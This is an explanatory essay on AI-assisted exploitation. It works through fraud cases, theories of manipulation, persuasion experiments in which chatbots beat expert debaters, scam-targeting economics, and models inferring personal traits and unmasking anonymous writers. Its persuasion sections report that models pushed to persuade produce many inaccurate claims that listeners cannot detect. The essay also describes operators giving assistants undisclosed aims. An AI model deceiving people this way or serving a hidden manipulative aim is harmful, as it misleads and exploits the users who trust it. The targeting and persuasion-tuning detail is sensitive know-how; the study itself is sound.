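# Manipulation, targeting and entrenchment by people and organisations that use AI

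## What exploitation needs, and what limited it before AI

The exploitation of people using AI covers fraud, deceptive selling, propaganda, blackmail and the control of closed groups. Criminals, companies, political operators, group leaders and governments can use machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from data, to choose targets, write to them and keep in contact. They may want money, labour, obedience, votes or intimate material. *Extraction* means taking any of these from someone against their interests, and people practised it long before computers. Whether AI makes extraction more frequent, larger, harder to notice or harder to undo depends partly on what limited it before. An ordinary mail fraud illustrates many of these limits.

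### A fraud by post

From 1994 to 2014, Patrice Runner ran a Montreal company that sold psychic services by mail. *United States v. Runner* (Calabresi, 2025), the appeals-court opinion upholding his conviction, describes the method. Runner rented lists of people who had already bought things by mail order, and he tended to choose lists of people over 55 with lower incomes. His company wrote to them in the name of Maria Duval, a real French psychic who had licensed her name but had no part in the mailings. The company claimed in these letters that Duval had foreseen a windfall, and asked for a completed questionnaire and up to $20. People who replied got a "reading" of sixteen to eighteen pages, which a computer assembled from stock text and their answers, along with a request for another $40. The company had about sixty different offers of charms, crystals and rituals, at around $45 each,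 and kept sending them for as long as the customer responded. It paid $2.81 each for rings that it advertised as gold and sapphire and sold for $19.

*Targeting* means using data about people to choose whom to approach, as with the rented lists. *Tailoring* means changing the message to suit the recipient, which Runner's company did cheaply by pasting questionnaire answers into a template. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Sentenced for Operating $175M Psychic Mass-Mailing Fraud Scheme* reports more than 1.3 million American victims. Calabresi gives a lower figure for the money than the $175 million in that title, at more than $150 million.

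Runner argued that everyone knows magic does not exist, and that he had harmed nobody because his customers got the hope, mystery and entertainment they were looking for. Earlier rulings by the same appeals court gave him some support, since they required prosecutors to show that a deceiver intended harm as well as deceit. But in 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, in the case of a painting contractor that had lied about the source of its supplies, that a material lie which tricks someone into handing over money is enough for fraud, even if the victim suffers no net loss. Extraction depends on how the victim fares, so a buyer who lost nothing by a lie would be a victim of fraud but not of extraction. At least those of Runner's customers who paid for a personal reading that nobody had performed were victims of both. A customer who enjoyed the letters as theatre and could spare the $45 is harder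 to classify.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Persuasion* changes a belief or choice by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. *Manipulation* changes it by bypassing the person's judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. *Coercion* gets compliance by threatening harm. *Deception* means deliberately planting a false belief, but true statements can also be used to manipulate. For example, there is some evidence that patients agree to an operation more readily when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate.

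Philosophers have looked for a single feature common to all manipulation, without much success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) covers the main attempts. One view defines manipulation as hidden influence, which includes misdirection but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, since the target can hardly fail to notice them. Another treats it as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason. This fits how Iago manipulates Othello but leaves out peer pressure, which can be sincere. A third view, that manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion, includes peer pressure but excludes pure misdirection. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation involves either deception or playing on a supposed weakness, and the definition above follows that pattern. This doesn't explain why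 the two belong together, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter, ends with the suspicion that no definition will capture the idea. The distinction is still useful for studying exploitation, because a deceiver needs only a falsehood, whereas someone who plays on a weakness must first find out what it is, and data about people helps with that.

Advertising and "nudges" (small changes in how a choice looks, meant to steer people towards the better option) are borderline cases. Defenders of nudges point out that a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a packed subway train who cannot avoid bumping into people, but who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse influencing someone on purpose. But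 a surgeon who frames the odds to persuade a patient to have a needed operation may manipulate the patient without extracting anything. Most of the disputed cases become easier to judge if one asks separately whether the means were manipulative and whether anything was extracted.

Coercion often grows out of manipulation. Lawrence Ray moved into his daughter's dormitory at Sarah Lawrence College in about 2010. *Lawrence Ray Sentenced For Years-Long Predatory Crimes Against Students* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes how he deprived students of sleep, humiliated them, turned them against their families and exploited their mental-health troubles until they confessed to damage they had not done. He then made them pay him with their parents' savings and new credit lines, and forced them into unpaid labour and prostitution. He groomed one woman and collected explicit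 photographs of her, then used the photographs as a threat, along with physical violence, to keep her in commercial sex, from which he took millions of dollars.

Runner was a businessman, and Ray led a small group. With AI, the corresponding figure is the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs an AI system and gains from its effect on others. An operator may be a fraud ring, a shop with a sales assistant on its website, a campaign, a sect or a ministry. Unlike Runner, some operators can take an assistant that people already consult and give it a *hidden aim*, a goal they do not disclose to the user.

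### Labour, notice and exit

Neither Ray nor Runner could give individual attention to a large number of victims. Ray got millions of dollars out of one person, but he had to live among his victims to do it. Runner wrote to millions of people by sending nearly the same letter to tens of thousands of them each week. When a customer paid for a psychic service, his staff either did nothing or sent back something generic. Individual attention for a million customers would have required a large and fairly skilled workforce, which payments of $45 probably could not have supported. Employees are also potential witnesses, and four of Runner's associates pleaded guilty.

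The next limit was the risk of being noticed, though the Runner case suggests it was weak. He hid behind shell companies in Canada and Hong Kong and lived in five countries in turn. The mailings went on for about twenty years, until the American government brought civil actions in 2014. Under a 2016 settlement, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Permanently Shuts Down International “Psychic” Mail Fraud Scheme*, his company and several associates accepted a permanent ban on such mailings. A grand jury indicted Runner in 2018, Spain extradited him in 2020, and a jury convicted him in 2023. Many customers must have seen through the letters long before the government acted, but they could only stop paying, which did nothing to protect the others.

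Victims could also leave. Runner's victims had only to stop answering, although other mail frauds could still reach them because he traded mailing lists with those frauds. The 2016 settlement therefore forbade the defendants to use or sell the names of people who had responded. Ray's victims found it much harder to leave, because he had cut them off from their families and drained their money, and he held damaging material on at least one of them. Those obstacles explain much of why people stayed, whether or not one accepts the disputed idea of "brainwashing". *Entrenchment* is the state in which extraction continues because victims, rivals or authorities can no longer end it easily, and Ray achieved it over a handful of people.

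### A simple accounting

A piece of arithmetic shows how these limits combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and not an estimate of any real scheme:

expected take = people approached × reach × compliance × monthly take per victim × expected months

*Reach* is the share of the people approached who take in the message, and *compliance* is the share of the people reached who do what the operator wants. For the last term, suppose that extraction from a victim has the same chance q of ending each month. The chance that the victim is still paying in month n is (1 − q)^(n−1), and adding up those chances over all months gives 1/q, the expected number of months the victim pays. The monthly chance q is the chance that someone notices multiplied by the chance that being noticed ends the extraction.

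Suppose an operator approaches 10,000 people, reaches 10% of them and gets 2% of those to comply. The 20 victims bring in $500 a month each, or $10,000 a month in total. If the chance of being noticed in a month is 0.2, and being noticed ends the exploitation half the time, then q, the monthly chance that it ends, is 0.1. The expected duration is ten months and the expected total is $100,000. Halving both chances lowers q to 0.025, which raises the expected duration to forty months and the total to $400,000 with the same number of victims. Approaching ten times as many people at the original chances raises the total to $1 million.

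Assuming "everything else as it was" is generous, because more approaches mean more people who might complain. If the tenfold expansion also doubled the chance of being noticed, the take would be $500,000. A constant q is also generous, because victims differ. Suppose half of them leave with a chance of 0.5 each month and the other half with a chance of 0.02. The first half stay two months on average and the second half fifty, so about 96% of the money comes from the half who find it hard to leave. Something similar seems to have happened to Runner's customers. The Justice Department's totals average roughly $135 per victim, or three payments of $45, but some victims made dozens of payments and lost thousands of dollars.

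The formula also leaves out costs, including the cost of labour, which limited exploitation before AI. In the first example the operator takes $10 for every person approached. That covers a posted letter but usually not an hour of conversation with a capable swindler, so before AI an operator could afford that hour only for victims with a lot to lose. Runner took in even less per approach, about $3 a letter, based on the 56 million letters reported in Newser's *Man Behind Decadeslong 'Psychic' Scam Learns His Fate* (2023). A language model, meaning an AI system trained on text that can write and hold a conversation, makes the hour much cheaper. As for the quality of the conversation, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably does not yet extend outside the laboratory.

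### How good were the master manipulators?

There is little evidence that the compliance term was already high for people who knew the tricks. Two of the best-known tricks use a sequence of requests. With the "foot in the door", one asks for something small and then for something bigger. With the "door in the face", one makes an extreme request, and after it is refused, makes the modest request one intended from the start. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the experiments and found correlations with compliance of .17 and .15, even under the best conditions. Correlations of that size account for about 2 to 3% of the variation in who complies. Both techniques also needed a request that served a good cause, which makes them harder to use for fraud, though a sham charity might meet that condition.

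Refusing a large request has a small but real effect on whether people agree to a lesser one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini's team asked students in Arizona to take young delinquents to the zoo for two hours, and many more agreed if they had just refused to volunteer at a detention centre for two years. Oliver Genschow, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that his group put the same requests to 410 people in Cologne about 45 years later and got almost the same pattern. Both studies tested whether people would agree to a stranger's request to help with an outing, which is a much smaller commitment than handing over their savings.

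The evidence does not support the idea that manipulators are unusually gifted. Psychologists group three overlapping traits as the "dark triad": psychopathy (callous and impulsive), Machiavellianism (cynical and scheming) and narcissism. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, combined 143 studies and found correlations with intelligence of about −.08 for psychopathy and .02 for each of the other two. Michels adds that there is no convincing evidence that people with these traits get ahead. They also don't seem to read others unusually well. In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a more recent meta-analysis, the correlation with the ability to understand what other people think and feel was −.23 for psychopathy, −.09 for Machiavellianism and indistinguishable from zero for narcissism.

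However, *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a later meta-analysis that does link Machiavellianism with fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits in powerful people, argues that people with these traits are hard to recognise and may want power more than others do, which could help them gain it without being especially clever. This seems plausible, and it fits Runner, whose letters were not subtle. But if willingness to exploit people does not come with skill at it, many willing people have lacked the skill, and a machine that supplies it would help them more than it would help naturally persuasive people.

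Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became notorious in 2018 for acquiring the data of millions of Facebook users and claiming it could influence voters by targeting their personalities. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. It concluded that the firm had built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and that some staff were worried about their leaders' public statements about the firm's influence. It found no involvement by the firm in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries.

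The ICO investigated how data was handled and did not measure whether anyone's vote changed. The political scientist Eitan Hersh told the US Senate, according to Tufts Now, that nobody had produced public evidence that Cambridge Analytica's targeting worked. The Nation's *What Netflix’s ‘Great Hack’ Gets Wrong About Cambridge Analytica* gives a reason to doubt that it could have, citing a review of 49 field experiments in which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that most paid persuasion in general elections has no discernible effect on which candidate people choose. However, the psychologist Michal Kosinski, whose research pioneered many of the techniques, told Andrews (2018) that psychological targeting is an effective tool of mass persuasion. Kosinski may be right that advertisers can move some people by matching messages to their personalities, but nobody has shown that Cambridge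 Analytica did so in 2016.

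## How well AI persuades in conversation, and why

Experiments can test whether a message changes anyone's mind, which the Cambridge Analytica investigation could not do. Since 2025, several research groups have had language models try to persuade thousands of people, mostly on political questions. Their results are the best evidence on how AI affects compliance once someone is listening.

### How a persuasion experiment works

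Each participant first rates, from 0 to 100, how much they agree with a statement, for instance that the government should adopt some policy. Software then randomly assigns the participant to a persuader or to a control group. The persuader, either a person or a language model, argues for the statement in a text chat. Members of the control group typically chat about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the average final rating among those assigned to a persuader minus the average in the control group.

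Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start at 45, the persuader's group ends at 58 and the control group ends at 46. The effect is 12 points. Without the control group, the estimate would have been 13, which would be misleading because people's answers vary a little when they answer the same question twice, and a pleasant chat on any topic may make them more agreeable. Random assignment means that the groups differ only by chance in age, politics or stubbornness.

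These points measure how far participants moved on average, not the percentage who were persuaded. An average of 12 could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that a quarter moved by 48 and the rest didn't move. If everyone started at 30, nobody would reach agreement in the first case, but a quarter would in the second. That difference matters a lot to an operator who needs people to agree.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

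The hardest test of AI against human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which humans and AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to argue by supplying information.

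The study gave the human persuaders a fair chance. The researchers ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the top tenth. They hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them vote on which positions to argue. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

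| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Effect against control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week with the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | About three hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
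| AI | 6 models | Instructions to supply information | about 13 |

AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, the tournament's top performers by 5.6, the canvassers by 5.9 and the random workers by 8.2. Its lead held on all ten issues. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

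The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They came back writing longer messages with about half as many claims again, but their improvement of one point was within the range of chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it. (The lead of 4.6 comes from pooling the AI results of three experiments.)

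Slowing the AI down did close the gap. A debater took about 95 seconds over a reply of 54 words, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. For one group of participants, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for messages of 51 words. Models keep to a word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day:

limit for the day = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

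Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model has averaged 60 words by the halfway point and the target is 51, its next limit is (51 − 30) / 0.5, or 42 words. The slowed AI's messages averaged 55 words, and it did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points.

Changing a survey answer costs nothing, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Most of the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from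 larger gifts, as the share of people who donated was only 6 percentage points higher.

The AI's effect was more than three times that of professionals, but the participants were giving away pennies they had only just received. Giving 21 pence to a genuine charity is not extraction, and nobody knows whether the AI would keep its advantage if it asked for one of Patrice Runner's $45 payments, let alone someone's savings. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium. They could not use their voice or physical presence, the platform blocked copying and pasting, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. Experienced salespeople or negotiators might have done better than the groups in the table.

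### Why earlier comparisons ended in a draw

As late as mid-2025, the evidence suggested that language models persuade about as well as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The difference between AI and human persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), which is indistinguishable from zero.

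Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and much of what they found was already old. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five of those seven used GPT-3 or closely related models. Results varied widely between studies. Neither the model nor the format explained the variation on its own, but with only twelve estimates, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

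AI has since been found to persuade more in conversation than through a single written message. In a study of nearly 77,000 British adults, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared the effect of chatting with a model to that of reading a 200-word message it had written. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points, and a chat moved participants by about 3 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved readers by 6.9 points, and a chat added 3.6. A few months earlier, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear gain from interaction, but their experiment was much smaller.

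Newer models also seem to be more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that earlier work by the same group could not distinguish AI's effect from that of human campaign material, but that the models tested in August 2025 were more persuasive than such material. The length limit in the older studies may also have mattered. When a person and a model each write one message of under 200 words, the model cannot benefit from its speed, and in the 2026 experiments too, a slowed-down AI was only about as persuasive as people. If so, the old result was probably correct for short, single messages.

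### Selling a candidate

Most of these experiments concern policies, on which many people have no settled view. Hause Lin's team tried what ought to be a harder task, having chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The American sample was 2,306 people, who knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

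A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris on policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, those who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points. The Spokesman-Review reports that about one participant in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, said the chat had brought them over to the chatbot's candidate. By comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote.

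The largest shift came in a side experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that about 500 people took part, and that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade in general. By the autumn of 2024, Americans had heard much more about Trump than about psychedelics. If AI persuades best where people have heard least, that would help a swindler sell an invented investment, because the victim knows only what the swindler has told them about it, though none of these experiments tested that.

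### Which models persuade best, and how to improve them

An operator's choice of model makes some difference. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in two experiments about the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side. On immigration, a chat raised that share by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Some of that gap may reflect time rather than skill, since a seven-turn chat takes up more of a person's attention than a one-minute video.

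In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The margins of error on these averages overlap, but the order was the same on both topics. The models almost never declined the task. Chen and colleagues mention one conversation in the second experiment in which Claude refused to take a side and discussed both.

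An operator can also make a model more persuasive. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models on 707 political issues and found that using ten times the computing power in a model's initial training was associated with only 1.6 points more persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

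For their own post-training, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and the second model picked the one to send. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the openly available models, which had been 7.3 points. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. Many models of that size run on a laptop, where no company can supervise their use. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points.

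Training a model only to imitate successful conversations did not measurably increase its persuasiveness. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) did find a gain of 0.30 SD from training on persuasive arguments. But its 835 participants read texts instead of chatting, and the gain was measured against a model trained on conspiracy websites, so the two results do not clearly conflict.

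### Many claims, delivered fast

The *Science* study also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions drawn from the psychology of persuasion were less effective. Two of them did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing" (a method built on listening and exchanging experiences). Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point.

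The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that conditions with more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Lin's team forbade its chatbots to use facts, which made them far less persuasive, according to Waldron. Rand (2025), in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, likewise concludes from that study that the models relied more on relevant facts and evidence than on sophisticated psychological techniques.

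The experiment with the slowed AI fits this account. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and both ratings fell by nearly 12 points. Their sense of being understood and their enjoyment fell by about half as much. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

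However, thirteen averages is a small sample, and the limits changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims all at once. The debaters' own figures also suggest that the number of claims only partly explains persuasiveness. Coaching raised their count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was only as persuasive as the debaters. Either extra claims bring diminishing returns, or good debaters get more out of each claim than the AI does.

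The main dissenting study, by Chen, Kalla and Le, borrowed the instruction to use facts and evidence and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped Claude and Grok, but in the second experiment it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not shift opinions more. Opinions shifted most in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition, although a chatbot may suggest a petition because the other person is already being persuaded. The study rated how prominent the evidence was and did not count claims, so a model could score low on sources while making many assertions. The safest conclusion is that making more claims helps, and that asking for facts is not a reliable way to make every model as persuasive as possible.

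Nobody has established why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing, or that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Which explanation is right affects whether this is persuasion or manipulation, because someone who is swayed by the length of a list, rather than by a good reason in it, has not judged the reasons at all.

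### When the claims are false

Raters in the *Science* study judged 81% of the models' claims accurate, but that share fell in the most persuasive conditions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o dropped from 78% accurate to 62% when instructed to provide information, and GPT-4.5 dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI fully optimised for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

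David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 studies, told Scientific American that a model pushed to make more claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and makes some up. Lin's chatbots were told to stay factual but still made errors, and in all three countries they made more when arguing for right-leaning candidates. But in the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

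Making false claims does not by itself seem to make a model more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it persuaded no better. This was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The 2026 experiments provide stronger evidence, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also failed to notice the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

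At full speed, 37 claims in about 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, including the time both sides spend typing. A participant could in principle inspect and reject each claim, as the definition of persuasion requires, but hardly anyone could check them at that pace. An operator who knows the claims are false is deceiving people, but one who only tells a model to be as convincing as possible may create the same false beliefs without intending to. A fraudster has to lie, because the promised windfall does not exist, and these results suggest that listeners would be unlikely to distinguish the false claims from the true ones. People may be warier when their own money is at stake than when a stranger is discussing tax policy, but none of these studies tested this.

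### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. According to Vargiu and Nai, about a third remained after a month in Lin's American experiment.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the 2026 experiments to rate the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did so. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1 after about four and a half months, and found no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations.

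Only a small part of the effect remained, but it lasted long enough that participants were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. How much the fading matters depends on the operator's goal. A campaign needs a changed mind to last until polling day, and a group leader needs it to last for years, but a thief needs only the few minutes it takes to send a payment. An operator can also talk to the same person again. These figures all measure effects after brief contact, and the researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would maintain or strengthen the effect.

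### What paid volunteers cannot show

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid, so reach, in the terms of the earlier arithmetic, was close to 100%. Outside a paid survey, most people would not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. If only 5% of the people an operator approached had such a conversation, a 12-point effect would average 0.6 points across everyone approached. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online material varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so a dull message may have more effect overall than a very persuasive chatbot if it reaches many more people.

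Some signs suggest that people will listen to AI persuaders. Participants in the *Science* study could have left after two turns with their full fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Knowing that the persuader is a machine does not seem to protect people much, since Lin's participants knew and still changed their ratings. But the persuader in these chats had no opponent, whereas in a real campaign people also hear counterarguments from the other side, friends, newspapers and rival chatbots.

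The participants and persuaders were also strangers who expected nothing from each other afterwards. Many frauds depend on trust built over weeks, and a persuader whom the victim already trusts, whether human or AI, may do much better than these figures suggest. Text chats also provide little evidence about telephone or video calls, where a practised human voice might restore some of the persuasiveness that the debaters lost by typing. The experiments measure how well AI can win an argument. Evidence about what it can take from people has to come from actual cases, because no ethics committee would let researchers try to persuade participants to hand over their savings.

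## Choosing victims and tailoring the approach

The persuasion experiments assigned people to persuaders at random, but a swindler tries to spend time only on people who are likely to pay. Every wrong guess wastes some work. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out the economics of these mistakes ten years before chatbots became common.

### Why a swindler wants most people to ignore him

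Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why scammers who promise a share of a fortune to anyone who helps to release it so often mention Nigeria, which many people now associate with this fraud. In one online catalogue of these emails, the money was supposedly in Nigeria in 51% of cases and in some other West African country in another 34%. The scammers invent their stories, so they could just as easily claim to be writing from somewhere else.

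Herley attributes this to the cost of labour. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to correspond at length with everyone who answers, and many of them back out before paying. An absurd story makes sceptical people delete the email at once, so most replies come from people who are likely to pay.

The model calls a person viable if the swindler would succeed in getting money out of them. Let d be the viable share of the population, C the cost of working on one person, and G the net profit from a viable one. Working on everyone pays if the gains from viable people exceed the losses on the rest:

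d × G > (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to d > C / (G + C)

G is what remains after subtracting the cost C, so G + C is the full amount a victim pays. The break-even share is the cost of one lead divided by one victim's payment. If a swindler puts $20 of labour into each lead and a victim pays $2,000, at least 1% of the leads must be viable for the swindler to break even.

Now suppose only 100 of 100,000 people are viable, and the swindler has a filter that selects half of them and, by mistake, 1% of everyone else. The table compares a human swindler with an AI system that handles each lead for 20 cents. The numbers are invented, and the AI is assumed to get money out of viable people as reliably as the human does.

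| Who works the leads | Whom they work on | Leads | Victims | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, $20 a lead | Everyone | 100,000 | 100 | $2,000,000 | −$1,800,000 |
| Human, $20 a lead | People the filter selects | 1,049 | 50 | $20,980 | $79,020 |
| AI, $0.20 a lead | Everyone | 100,000 | 100 | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| AI, $0.20 a lead | People the filter selects | 1,049 | 50 | $210 | $99,790 |

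The filter makes the human's fraud profitable by raising the viable share of leads from 0.1% to 4.8%. It also spares half of the viable people, because finding them would mean working through too many false leads. With AI, the break-even share falls from 1% to 0.01%, which is below the unfiltered 0.1%, so those people lose their protection. The filter now reduces profit, because each victim it misses costs the operator $2,000 and each false lead costs only 20 cents. Herley mentions this case only in passing, using spam as the example, and says there is little point in restraint if an attack costs nothing.

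Expensive false leads protect people most when viable victims are rare. In one of Herley's examples, when the viable share of the population falls from 10% to 1%, the number of victims falls by a factor of almost 24, because the swindler also has to become choosier. Variety among victims also protects them. If one fraud works on everyone in the viable 1%, the swindler maximises profit by attacking 34% of them. If they have twenty different weaknesses, each needing its own fraud, that figure drops to about 2%. Cheap AI labour would weaken both protections. It should also make absurd stories less useful, since a swindler who can afford to talk to doubters may as well tell a story that more people believe.

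Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed, and that the Nigerian ones may come from beginners copying an easy, familiar format. That would undermine Herley's explanation of the Nigerian emails, but the break-even condition would still hold. A bigger problem for the AI version of the argument is that more conversations mean more people who might complain, so filtering may still be worthwhile because it helps scammers avoid notice.

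Herley also doubted that swindlers could build accurate filters to find rare victims. A good filter might need hundreds of known victims to learn from, and a swindler without a good filter cannot find that many. Language models may partly solve this problem, because they can infer a lot about a stranger without examples of fraud victims.

### What ordinary text gives away

People rarely state their age and income in a post, but they mention rent, university deadlines, part-time shifts and grandchildren. Each remark is weak evidence on its own, but a model can combine hundreds of them much faster than a person could.

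*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to infer personal traits. On posts by invented people, all three were right 87 to 89% of the time across eight traits: age, sex, education, income, occupation, relationship status, current location and place of birth. The researchers also used 93,591 real Reddit comments by 208 people, but could check only age and sex. The simplest method got about 92% of these right, although it failed on seven people whose comment histories were too long for the model. The researchers' own method got 85% right.

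The scoring was fairly generous. An age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and a random guess at someone's sex would be right half the time. But the researchers had removed comments that directly disclosed these facts, and newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o. Their method also traced each guess to particular posts, typically about 3% of what a person had written. From those posts alone, a model could recover the trait 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of randomly chosen posts.

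Patrice Runner chose his targets by age and income, renting mailing lists of older people with little money. An operator can now estimate both traits from public posts. But none of the eight traits in the experiments is gullibility, loneliness or desperation, and Herley warns that being rich does not make someone a viable target, since the swindler still has to get the money out. The experiments show that models can infer a stranger's demographic traits, but not that those traits predict who will pay.

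### Putting a name to anonymous writing

Many people write about their debts, illnesses and affairs only because they think they are anonymous. An operator who can identify them can contact them, and perhaps use what they wrote to threaten them.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test, reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models a single text, with no web search or list of candidates, and asked who had written it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 17%.

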